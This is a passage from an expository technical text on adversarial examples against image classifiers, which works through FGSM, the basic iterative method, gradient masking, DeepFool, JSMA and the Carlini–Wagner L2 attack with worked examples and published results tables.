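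The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that are genuinely associated with the target class, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. This fits the calculation above, where the weak evidence is real but easily reversed. They do not claim that these features are the only cause of adversarial examples, and they cite examples by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network cannot learn anything useful.

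There is still no consensus on why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In toy models, they found that changing the overlap changed the robustness, and that changing the robustness also changed the overlap. In ResNet18, an image network, they tested only the effect of robustness on overlap, which is weaker evidence about the cause. The linear calculation still applies within this account. In the toy classifiers of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an iterative attack found perturbations that lined up with a linear prediction, even after a ReLU was added.

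Salvatore and colleagues raise a different difficulty, that a purely linear theory does not easily explain why attacks with many steps do so much better than FGSM. On the example classifier, five steps of 0.02 end exactly where one step of 0.10 ends, because the signs of the gradient never change, so the extra steps gain nothing. The advantage of many steps on real networks is therefore evidence of curvature. It does not refute the weaker claim that networks are linear enough for one step to fool them often.

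### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into a loop. They measure pixel values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 on their scale is about 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1. The basic iterative method works as follows:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image.
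3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign. Kurakin and his co-authors set α = 1, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.
4. Clip each value so that it is within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.
5. Go back to step 2, for min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps in all.

The formula gives 5 steps for a budget of 4, 10 for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. Each is slightly more than the number a pixel needs to reach the edge of its allowed range, which leaves a few steps for corrections. The clipping is a projection, like the one in Biggio's attack.

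Short steps help because the error in a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the step's length. Dividing one step into k equal parts makes the error of each part about k² times smaller, so the total error over k parts is about k times smaller. The attacker also gets a new gradient after every part and can use it to reverse earlier changes.

Suppose that changing two pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by 3δ₁ − 10δ₁² + δ₂, and that each pixel can change by at most 0.3. Both slopes are positive at the original image, so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.3. This overshoots the first pixel's best value of 0.15 so far that its contribution falls to zero, and the loss rises by 0.3, all from the second pixel. Three steps of 0.1 move the first pixel to 0.1, then to 0.2, then back to 0.1 because the slope has changed sign, while the second pixel climbs to 0.3. The loss rises by 0.5, close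 to the maximum of 0.525. Further steps of 0.1 would keep moving the first pixel between 0.1 and 0.2, which is one reason later attacks control the step size, in addition to starting from random points.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet network from Google, using all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy even at ε = 2, but raising ε to 32 reduced it little further. Above 32, accuracy fell towards zero at ε = 128, where people cannot recognise the images either. The iterative method did better than FGSM for ε below 48.

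They also ran a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class that the network considers least likely. At ε = 16, on about a hundred random images for each attack, the network's accuracy was:

| Attack | Adversarial images | Photographs of printed adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% |

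Any image classified as the least likely class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so the basic method was missing many adversarial examples. The ranking of the methods reverses when the images are printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks produce subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy.

A similar trade-off appears when the attacker transfers the images to another network. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares FGSM with a ten-step iterative attack on 1,000 images, using a ResNet-50 to compute the gradients and a budget of 16/255. On the ResNet-50 itself, FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of the images and the iterative attack on 99.6%. When the same attacked images were given to VGG-16, FGSM succeeded on 54.6% and the iterative attack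 on 36.5%. Momentum variants, designed for such transfer, add a decaying sum of the earlier gradients to each new one before taking the sign, which steadies the direction from step to step. In this benchmark, adding momentum to the iterative attack raised its success rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%, with 99.9% on ResNet-50.

### Training that defeats only one step

Curvature can also make a network resist FGSM without making it robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) observe in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training on single-step examples can reach a low loss in two ways. The network can learn to classify every image within the budget correctly, or its loss surface can develop sharp bends close to the training images, so that the gradient there leads to harmless perturbations. The training objective rewards both equally. The second is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial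 examples remain nearby but the gradient no longer leads to them.

They examined an Inception v3 network that Kurakin's group had trained on single-step examples aimed at the least likely class. One step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. (The paper describes this as getting "within 19%" of the best loss, which would mean that the single step was stronger against the adversarially trained network, but the argument requires it to be weaker.) The average gradient was larger after adversarial training, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the loss surface had not become flat.

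To escape the bends, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that spends half the budget on a random step, computes the gradient there, and spends the other half on its sign. With a budget of 16/256, the error rates were:

| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
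| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One-step examples made for Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The attack used in training lowered the network's accuracy by less than five percentage points. Adding a random step to the attack removed most of this apparent protection, and it lowered accuracy more than adding a second gradient step did. On this network, the gradient at the original image was therefore a worse guide than a random direction. Adversarial examples made for a different network also fooled it more often than examples made for this network.

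Goodfellow's adversarially trained maxout network shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Its error rate was 17.9% on FGSM examples made for it and 19.6% on examples made for the original network. The difference is small, and much of the network's apparent robustness may be real, but a test that uses the same single step as training cannot show how much.

Adding the random step to the training does not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network until it correctly classified over 90% of examples made with the random step, but a 20-step attack still reduced its accuracy to 18.0%. They instead proposed taking some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot distort. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but white-box attacks with a random or second step did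 about as much damage as before. However, *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) adds one of three penalty terms to the training loss and reports networks that also withstand multi-step attacks.

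## DeepFool and the saliency map attack: nearest boundaries and fewest pixels

FGSM and the basic iterative method work within a budget that the attacker sets in advance. Two attacks from November 2015 instead look for the smallest perturbation, as L-BFGS did, but without the repeated searches over c that made it slow. Both calculate what to change from a linear approximation of the class scores instead of from the loss. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary in L2 distance. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to reach a chosen label by changing as few pixels as possible.

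### The distance to a flat boundary

Take two classes and a linear score f(x) = w · x + b whose sign decides the label. A step changes the score fastest when it runs parallel to w, by ‖w‖₂ per unit of L2 distance. To bring the score to zero, the attacker must therefore move at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and the perturbation of exactly that length is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

For the grey image of the example classifier, the formula gives the known smallest perturbation, (−0.133, 0.067, −0.133), which has length 0.2. DeepFool finds it in one step and has no budget or constant to tune.

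On a real network, the steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. For the grey image, this gives a length of 0.204 and a margin of −0.012, which puts the image just inside class B.

### The nearest of several classes

With more than two classes, the current class y has a boundary with every other class k, at the points where the two scores are equal. The same formula gives the distance to each:

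d_k = |f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖w_k − w_y‖₂

The nearest class is the one with the smallest d_k, which isn't always the class with the second-highest score. Suppose one class trails by 1 and its gap closes by 2 per unit of distance, while another trails by 2 and its gap closes by 8. The first boundary is 0.5 away and the second is 0.25 away.

For a linear classifier this is exact. For a neural network, DeepFool uses the gradient of each class score in place of the weights and repeats the calculation:

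1. Compute every class score and its gradient with respect to the pixels at the current image.
2. Estimate the distance to each other class and pick the nearest.
3. Step to the estimated boundary with that class.
4. If the label is still the original one, return to step 1 from the new image.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for solving an equation, which follows the tangent to the point where it reaches zero, then draws a new tangent there.

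Each round of DeepFool needs a backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes on ImageNet. The attack library CleverHans therefore lets users set how many classes DeepFool tests (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). A low setting saves time but may leave out the nearest class. The published algorithm has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

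DeepFool also works with other measures of perturbation size. Under L∞, the step changes every pixel value by the same amount, |f_k − f_y| divided by the L1 norm of w_k − w_y, and the sign of each pixel's entry in w_k − w_y gives the direction. With two classes, this is an FGSM step whose length is computed from the scores instead of set by a budget. On the grey image, DeepFool again finds the true distance to the boundary, 0.12.

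### Distances and running times

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with L-BFGS and FGSM on six networks. They divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image and averaged the ratios. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM | DeepFool time | L-BFGS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.11 s | over 4 s |
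| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.05 s | over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 1.1 s | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.22 s | over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 | 0.51 s | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 | 0.80 s | – |

(The ImageNet times are from a graphics processor and the others from a laptop.)

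DeepFool's main advantage over L-BFGS is speed. It was more than thirty times faster, and its perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller. The difference in perturbation size was much larger against FGSM, but the comparison put FGSM at a disadvantage. FGSM used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. Even under L∞, the measure that suits FGSM, DeepFool's perturbations were about two to three times smaller.

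The DeepFool paper concludes that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool a state-of-the-art network, but in its results for the two ImageNet networks, the perturbations are about 370 and 530 times smaller.

A second experiment used the attacks for training. Five extra rounds of training on DeepFool examples raised the average distance, as measured by DeepFool, by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network. Training on FGSM examples sometimes lowered that distance, and also raised the test error of Network in Network from 11.5% to 21.2%. The paper suggests that FGSM's perturbations are too large, and in support of this, enlarging DeepFool's perturbations two or three times before training reduced the benefit. The gains are less certain, because DeepFool was used both to generate the training examples and to measure the distance.

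### Why the steps can miss the nearest point

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. It can go wrong in length or in direction.

DeepFool's step can have the wrong length even when the boundary is flat. Suppose the attacker applies DeepFool to the example classifier but uses the difference between the two probabilities as the score, instead of the difference between the logits. At the grey image this score is 0.291 and its gradient has length 1.373, so the step has length 0.212. The step is in the right direction, but because the score curves, its tangent reaches zero slightly beyond the boundary. The label has then changed, so DeepFool stops without moving back towards the boundary.

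An error in direction is usually more costly. Imagine a two-pixel classifier whose score, after changes of δ₁ and δ₂, is

f = 0.2 − δ₁ − 10δ₁δ₂

At the original image, the second pixel has no effect on f, so the gradient is (−1, 0). DeepFool moves the first pixel by 0.2, reaches f = 0 in one step and stops. But once the first pixel has changed, the second strongly affects f. The nearest boundary point is at about (0.114, 0.075), a distance of 0.137, so DeepFool's perturbation is 46% longer than necessary.

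More steps would not necessarily help, because each step is the shortest route from the current image to the estimated boundary, but the steps combined may not be the shortest route from the original image.

On a smooth boundary, the line from the original image to the nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle. In the two-pixel case, the gradient at DeepFool's final point is (−1, −2), and the perturbation is 63 degrees away from the perpendicular. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) measured this angle on three CIFAR-10 networks in *SuperDeepFool*. The average cosine, which would be 1 for a perpendicular perturbation, was 0.89 on the small LeNet but 0.14 on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger network, WRN-28-10. On the two modern networks, DeepFool's perturbations were nearly parallel to the boundary where they ended.

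They also gradually shortened the ResNet-18 perturbations. The share of images that still fooled the network fell sharply only when the perturbations were down to about 90% of their original length, so many were longer than necessary, even without a change of direction. The deliberate 2% overshoot explains only a small part of the excess length.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, for two classes, DeepFool converges to the boundary if the image starts close enough to it and the gradient neither changes too quickly nor becomes too small. The proof does not establish which boundary point it reaches. On WRN-28-10, the median L2 size of the perturbation was 0.26 for DeepFool and 0.09 for their attack, which adds a step to correct the direction. The smallest possible perturbations have a median of at most 0.09, so DeepFool's median was at least 2.9 times theirs. The 2015 description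 of DeepFool's results as "good approximations" was based on a comparison with L-BFGS on smaller networks.

### Scoring pairs of pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced JSMA, a targeted attack that tries to keep the L0 size small. It changes a few pixels as much as possible, whereas DeepFool usually changes nearly every pixel a little.

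The attack starts from the Jacobian, a table that holds the derivative of every class score F_j with respect to every pixel value. For a target class t and a pair of pixels p and q, it computes two quantities:

α = ∂F_t/∂x_p + ∂F_t/∂x_q

β = Σ_{j≠t} (∂F_j/∂x_p + ∂F_j/∂x_q)

If both pixels brighten at the same rate, α is how fast the target's score rises and β is how fast the sum of all the other scores rises. A pair qualifies only if α is positive and β is negative, and the best pair has the largest −αβ.

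Papernot and colleagues score pairs because very few single pixels meet both conditions. In their example, one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but raises the other classes at 0.1. A second pixel lowers the other classes at 6 but lowers the target at 0.5. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of 26.6. Larger groups could offset more such flaws, but the number of combinations would grow rapidly.

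The search then runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image and find the best pair.
2. Set both pixels to 1, their maximum, and remove them from the search.
3. Stop if the label is now t, if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

The attack chooses pixels greedily, since it never restores one that later turns out to be unnecessary. A second version darkens pixels to 0 and reverses the two sign conditions.

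For the example classifier at the grey image, the derivatives of class B's probability are (−0.457, 0.229, −0.457). No pair of derivatives has a positive sum, so the brightening version cannot start. The darkening version sets the two outer pixels to 0, which gives a margin of −1.4 and the label B. Setting either one alone to 0 would have changed the label, so searching in pairs doubled the L0 size of the perturbation.

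### Logits or probabilities

The scores F_j can be logits or softmax probabilities. Carlini and Wagner call these versions JSMA-Z and JSMA-F, respectively. Papernot and colleagues defined the attack with probabilities but used logits in their experiments, because softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the saliency maps less accurate.

The choice between logits and probabilities affects more than numerical accuracy. Probabilities sum to 1, so any increase in the target's probability equals the total decrease in the others, and β = −α. The score −αβ is then α², so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest derivatives for the target class, which the attacker can find without comparing pairs. The argument that single pixels rarely qualify applies only to logits.

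Logits have a different weakness. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change α and β. With Z_A = m and Z_B = 0, the example classifier gives α = 0 for every pair when the target is B, so JSMA-Z cannot start in either direction. With Z_A = m/2 and Z_B = −m/2, the probabilities are identical, but the darkening version succeeds. Carlini and Wagner describe a related problem in which the attack rejects a pixel that raises the target logit by 10 if it also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, although that class may still have almost no probability.

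Experiments give mixed results on whether the attack works better with probabilities or logits. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, let the attack use the easiest target for each MNIST digit. The brightening version changed 17.9 pixels on average with probabilities and 52.0 with logits. Their later review with colleagues gives 34.8 for the probability version on MNIST, so the real difference may be smaller. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with random targets, the attack needed fewer changes with probabilities on MNIST (45 against 56) and with logits on CIFAR-10 (58 against 110). JSMA-F fails on networks trained with defensive distillation because the derivatives it needs round to zero.

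### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a LeNet-style network with 30,000 MNIST digits, aiming each digit at each of the nine wrong labels in turn. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, which allowed 112 changed pixels over 56 steps. It produced the target label in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784, and each took less than a second.

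The digit 1 was among the hardest targets and 8 among the easiest, which makes sense for an attack that can only add ink. The version that removes ink by darkening pixels succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink also removes information the network needs to recognise a digit. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there are few pixels to darken.

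A perturbation that changes few pixels can still be large by other measures. Turning 32 black pixels white gives an L2 size of 5.7, more than three times the average of 1.6 for L-BFGS on one of Szegedy's networks. The white specks are also easy to see. In an online study, people correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed. The study tested only whether people could still read the digits, although Papernot and colleagues conclude that people cannot perceive the perturbation.

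Wiyatno and Xu reduced the number of changes by letting each step consider every class and either increase or decrease pixel values. This untargeted version changed an average of 14.9 pixels per MNIST digit. When they changed each pixel in steps of 0.1, by at most 0.5 in total, the average rose to 31.5 pixels, but the L2 size of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

### The cost of searching pairs

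The pair search is fast on small images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so comparing each pixel with every other takes about 784², or 615,000, comparisons. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) reports that the CleverHans version makes nine adversarial MNIST images in two seconds on a dual-core laptop.

Inception v3 takes ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. Comparing every value with every other takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁰, or 2³⁶, comparisons, or about 2³⁵ if each pair is counted only once. This is over 100,000 times as many as on MNIST, and the attack must repeat the search after every pair it changes.

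Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on images of this size. They found that its success rate fell dramatically without the pair search, so they recorded both versions as failing on every ImageNet image. The computation required is an obstacle for JSMA-Z, but JSMA-F could have avoided the search by taking the two largest derivatives at each step, though the attack might still have failed.

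## The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, step by step

DeepFool stops when the label changes, even if a closer part of the boundary lies in another direction. Carlini and Wagner's attack, published nine months later, keeps refining the perturbation after it has succeeded. Like the L-BFGS attack, it is a targeted minimum-norm attack that minimises the sum of the distance and a loss, and repeats the search with different weights on the two terms. Carlini and Wagner's contribution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) was to test the parts separately. They compared seven losses and three ways of keeping pixel values in range, and built the attack from the choices that worked best.

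### Replacing the label with a function

The attacker wants the smallest δ for which label(x + δ) = t. The label has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner look for a function f with f(x′) ≤ 0 exactly when the label of x′ is t. They then move the condition into the objective:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here D measures distance, and c is a positive constant. Because c multiplies f, a larger c puts more weight on reaching the target label. In the L-BFGS attack, c multiplied the distance instead.

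In the table of the seven candidates, p* is the highest probability and Z* is the highest logit among the classes other than t. The notation (e)⁺ means max(e, 0), and softplus(e) means log(1 + exp(e)), a smooth version of (e)⁺.

| Function | Formula as printed | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − L(x′, t) | cross-entropy |
| f2 | (p* − p_t)⁺ | probabilities |
| f3 | softplus(p* − p_t) − log 2 | probabilities |
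| f4 | (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | probabilities |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | log-probability |
| f6 | (Z* − Z_t)⁺ | logits |
| f7 | softplus(Z* − Z_t) − log 2 | logits |

Two of the printed formulas do not meet the paper's condition. The formula for f1 is negative when the cross-entropy for the target exceeds 1, that is, when the target's probability is below 0.37. Minimising it would drive the image away from the target class. The formula for f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it is undefined.

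An earlier version of the paper suggests how the errors arose. Its functions were for untargeted attacks and used the true class y, with f1 = 1 − L(x′, y) and f5 = −log(2 − 2p_y). An untargeted attacker wants a high loss for the true class, so the sign of f1 made sense there, but it should have changed when the target replaced the true class.

f1 is easy to correct, since L(x′, t) minus a constant has the right direction. The natural correction of f5, −log(2p_t), is also L(x′, t) minus a constant, so the two corrected functions would have identical gradients. Their experimental results differ clearly, so at least one must have had another form. Taking the positive part of the corrected f5, which would stop it from falling once p_t reaches 0.5, would fit the results.

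The formula for f4 has a smaller flaw. It is zero only when the target class has a probability of at least 0.5, but with ten classes the target can be the most likely class at a much lower probability.

### Margin loss and cross-entropy on the example classifier

Carlini and Wagner chose f6, a margin loss, which measures how far the target's logit trails the highest other logit. To see how it differs from cross-entropy, take the grey image of the example classifier with B as the target and the squared L2 distance as D, as in the final attack. As before, the best perturbation of length s leaves a margin of 0.6 − 3s. With f6, the objective is therefore

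s² + c·max(0.6 − 3s, 0)

Before the boundary, lengthening the perturbation raises the first term at a rate of 2s and lowers the second at a rate of 3c. These rates are equal at s = 1.5c, so the optimum first reaches the boundary, at s = 0.2, when c = 2/15. A larger c does not move the optimum further, because beyond the boundary the second term is zero and a longer perturbation only raises the first.

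With targeted cross-entropy, the objective is

s² + c·log(1 + exp(0.6 − 3s))

The second term keeps falling after the label has changed. The optimum reaches the boundary at c = 4/15 and then moves past it.

| c | Best length with the margin loss | Best length with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.075 (label A) | 0.05 (label A) |
| 2/15 | 0.20 (label B) | 0.11 (label A) |
| 4/15 | 0.20 (label B) | 0.20 (label B) |
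| 0.5 | 0.20 (label B) | 0.31 (label B) |
| 1 | 0.20 (label B) | 0.47 (label B) |
| 2 | 0.20 (label B) | 0.64 (label B) |

So c only has to be large enough with the margin loss, but it has to be exactly right with cross-entropy. On this classifier, an attacker who tunes c carefully gets the same result with either loss.

### Searching for c

The code that Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, released for the attack tunes c as follows:

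1. Set c = 0.001.
2. Starting from the original image, take 10,000 steps of gradient descent on the objective. At every step, check the label, and keep the image if it is the closest success so far.
3. If no value of c has succeeded yet, multiply c by 10. Otherwise set c halfway between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded.
4. Return to step 2 until nine values of c have had their turn, then output the closest success from any of the runs.

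Suppose that every run on the grey image finds its optimum. With the margin loss, c = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 fail, and c = 1 succeeds at a distance of 0.2. The search then tries 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.156 and 0.128, and all but the last succeed at the same distance. With cross-entropy, the successful values are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.269, at distances of 0.47, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.201. Cross-entropy therefore needs the search to get close to 0.2, which the margin loss reaches at its first success.

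For the margin loss on a linear classifier, the smallest sufficient c is 2d/g, where d is the distance to the boundary and g is the rate at which the margin falls towards it. For the grey image, this is 2 × 0.2/3. An image twice as far from the boundary needs twice the c, and a network with logits 100 times larger needs a c 100 times smaller, so no single value suits all images and networks. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on MNIST and found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a range of 65,536 to 1. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values, as the formula would predict if images lie further from those networks' boundaries.

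On a real network, too large a c lengthens the perturbation even with the margin loss. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack with f6 on MNIST, using values of c from 0.01 to 100. It rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were longer. This can happen even if the optimum stays the same, because with a large c the first steps follow the gradient of f almost alone, and descent can end at a part of the boundary far from the original image.

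Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c that succeeds, which lets descent reduce both terms together. In 70% of cases, this rule of thumb gave a perturbation within 5% of the smallest found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. The code keeps the successful example closest to the original image from all the runs, which recovers some of the difference.

### A loss whose slope changes a millionfold

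Carlini and Wagner argue that cross-entropy does badly because no single constant c suits the whole search. If D is the plain L2 distance, the first small step away from the image increases D by exactly the step's length, so it lowers the objective only if f falls by more than 1/c per unit of length. They report that the average gradient of f1 was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. So c must exceed 2²⁰, about a million, for the search to leave the original image, although a value of about 2 would be enough near the boundary. When they tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average constant for f4 was indeed 10⁶.

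The argument is sound for some losses but not for targeted cross-entropy. The following table gives the slopes of four losses in a two-class classifier, meaning how fast each loss falls, per logit, as the true class's lead over the target shrinks. The last column is for an untargeted attack that minimises the log-probability of the true class, which is the same as maximising its cross-entropy.

| Lead of the true class | Margin loss (f6) | Targeted cross-entropy | Target's probability (f4) | Log-probability of the true class |
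|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 |
| Just above 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.993 |

The slopes of 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻¹ match the last column, not targeted cross-entropy, which is steepest at the original image. Rony and colleagues describe the problem for the true class, and the explanation fits that case. A trained network often gives the true class a probability very close to 1, so the cross-entropy for that class starts very low and rises by several orders of magnitude during the search.

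The problem is severe if we multiply the example classifier's logits by 20. The boundary stays where it was, but the grey image's margin rises to 12 and the probability of class A to 0.999994. An attacker who minimises s² plus c times the log-probability of A stalls within 0.017 of the original image unless c is above about 33. At the boundary, c = 1/75 would balance the two terms. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore about 2,500 times too large by the time the label changes, and it drives the image on to the edge of the pixel range.

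Targeted cross-entropy has the opposite problem: it overshoots the boundary. Its slope there is still half its maximum, and the loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class. The earlier version of the paper gives a related explanation for the untargeted loss. That loss has no lower limit, so descent can always improve the objective by moving the image farther from the original and making the classifier more confident in its wrong answer.

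The margin loss avoids both problems if logits change steadily between the original image and the adversarial example. To check this, Carlini and Wagner moved each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 in a straight line to its adversarial example. The target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The slope of f6 therefore stays roughly constant until the label changes, and then drops to zero.

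### When no constant is right

Carlini and Wagner call the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one, meaning that for some c > 0 the two have the same optimal solution. Whether this is true depends on f.

The margin loss f6 is zero at every image with the target label, so the objective at those images is just the distance. Raising c increases the objective at all other images. If the margin is still falling at a nonzero rate when it reaches zero, a large enough finite c ensures that none of these other images has a lower objective than the closest adversarial example. If the margin instead flattens out as it reaches zero, like (0.2 − s)³, the optimum stays slightly short of the boundary for every c and only approaches it as c grows.

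The earlier version of the paper makes the same general claim and adds that, for f2, f4 and f6 (the functions with a positive part), the optimal solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one as c goes to infinity. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) states the penalised problem for a constant that is "large enough".

Cross-entropy has no such guarantee. With a small c the best perturbation falls short of the boundary, with a large c it overshoots, and on a curved surface there may be no value of c that puts it exactly on the boundary. Suppose that a perturbation of length s leaves a margin of 0.6 − 375s⁴, so that the boundary is again at 0.2. With targeted cross-entropy, the best perturbation has length zero until c reaches about 0.089. Its length then jumps to 0.27, a third longer than necessary, and grows from there, so no value of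 c puts the optimum at 0.2. With the margin loss, the optimum jumps from zero to exactly 0.2 at c = 1/15 and stays there as c increases.

Even when the optimal solutions match, gradient descent may not find them. In this last case the margin has zero gradient at the original image, so descent starting there never moves, whatever c is. With c = 1, descent reaches the boundary only if it starts at least 0.037 away from the original image.

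Optimisation theory has other ways to handle such a constraint. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that penalty methods tend to converge slowly and that their weights are hard to choose. The researchers adjust the weight during a single run instead of searching over c.

### Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1

Unlike box-constrained L-BFGS, most optimisers have no built-in limits on the variables. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of adding them.

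Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. This can work poorly with an optimiser that stores information about earlier steps, because clipping changes the image without updating that information.

Clipped gradient descent lets the variables go outside the allowed range and clips them only inside f. If a variable reaches 1.3, f is computed with a pixel value of 1. A small change to the variable does not change f, so the derivative of f is zero there, even though a lower pixel value might reduce f.

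The third method is a change of variables. For each pixel value the attacker optimises a new variable w, which can be any real number, and sets

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser needs no limits.

This method is weak at the ends of the pixel range. As w changes, the pixel value changes at a rate of 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.02 for a pixel value of 0.01. For a pixel that is exactly black or white, the rate is zero and w would have to be infinite. This affects most pixels of an MNIST digit, which are exactly black.

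Carlini and Wagner mention in a footnote that they scale by slightly more than ½ to avoid dividing by zero. In the code, where pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, Carlini instead multiplies them by 1.999999 rather than 2 before applying the inverse of tanh, so a black pixel starts at w = −7.6 rather than minus infinity. His L0 attack code (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*) does the same.

This keeps the arithmetic finite, but a black pixel still responds to w only about a millionth as fast as a mid-grey one, so plain gradient descent would hardly move it. Carlini and Wagner mostly use Adam, an optimiser that sets each variable's step size from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient, so a variable with a tiny gradient can still take steps of a useful size. Even so, at the code's learning rate of 0.01, a black pixel needs hundreds of steps to become visibly grey. Carlini and Wagner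 found that plain gradient descent and descent with momentum gave solutions as good as Adam's but took much longer, perhaps partly because tanh is flat at its ends.

### The comparison of the seven functions

Carlini and Wagner compared all 21 combinations by attacking 1,000 random MNIST instances with each. For every instance they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps each, which comes to 200,000 gradient computations per instance and 200 million per combination. Most of these steps were a precaution, because Adam got to 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases.

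They report the results for the easiest target class of each image, for a random target and for the hardest target. With random targets, the average L2 distances and success rates were:

| Function | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2, probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
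| f3, probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4, probabilities | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5, log-probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f6, logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7, logits | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

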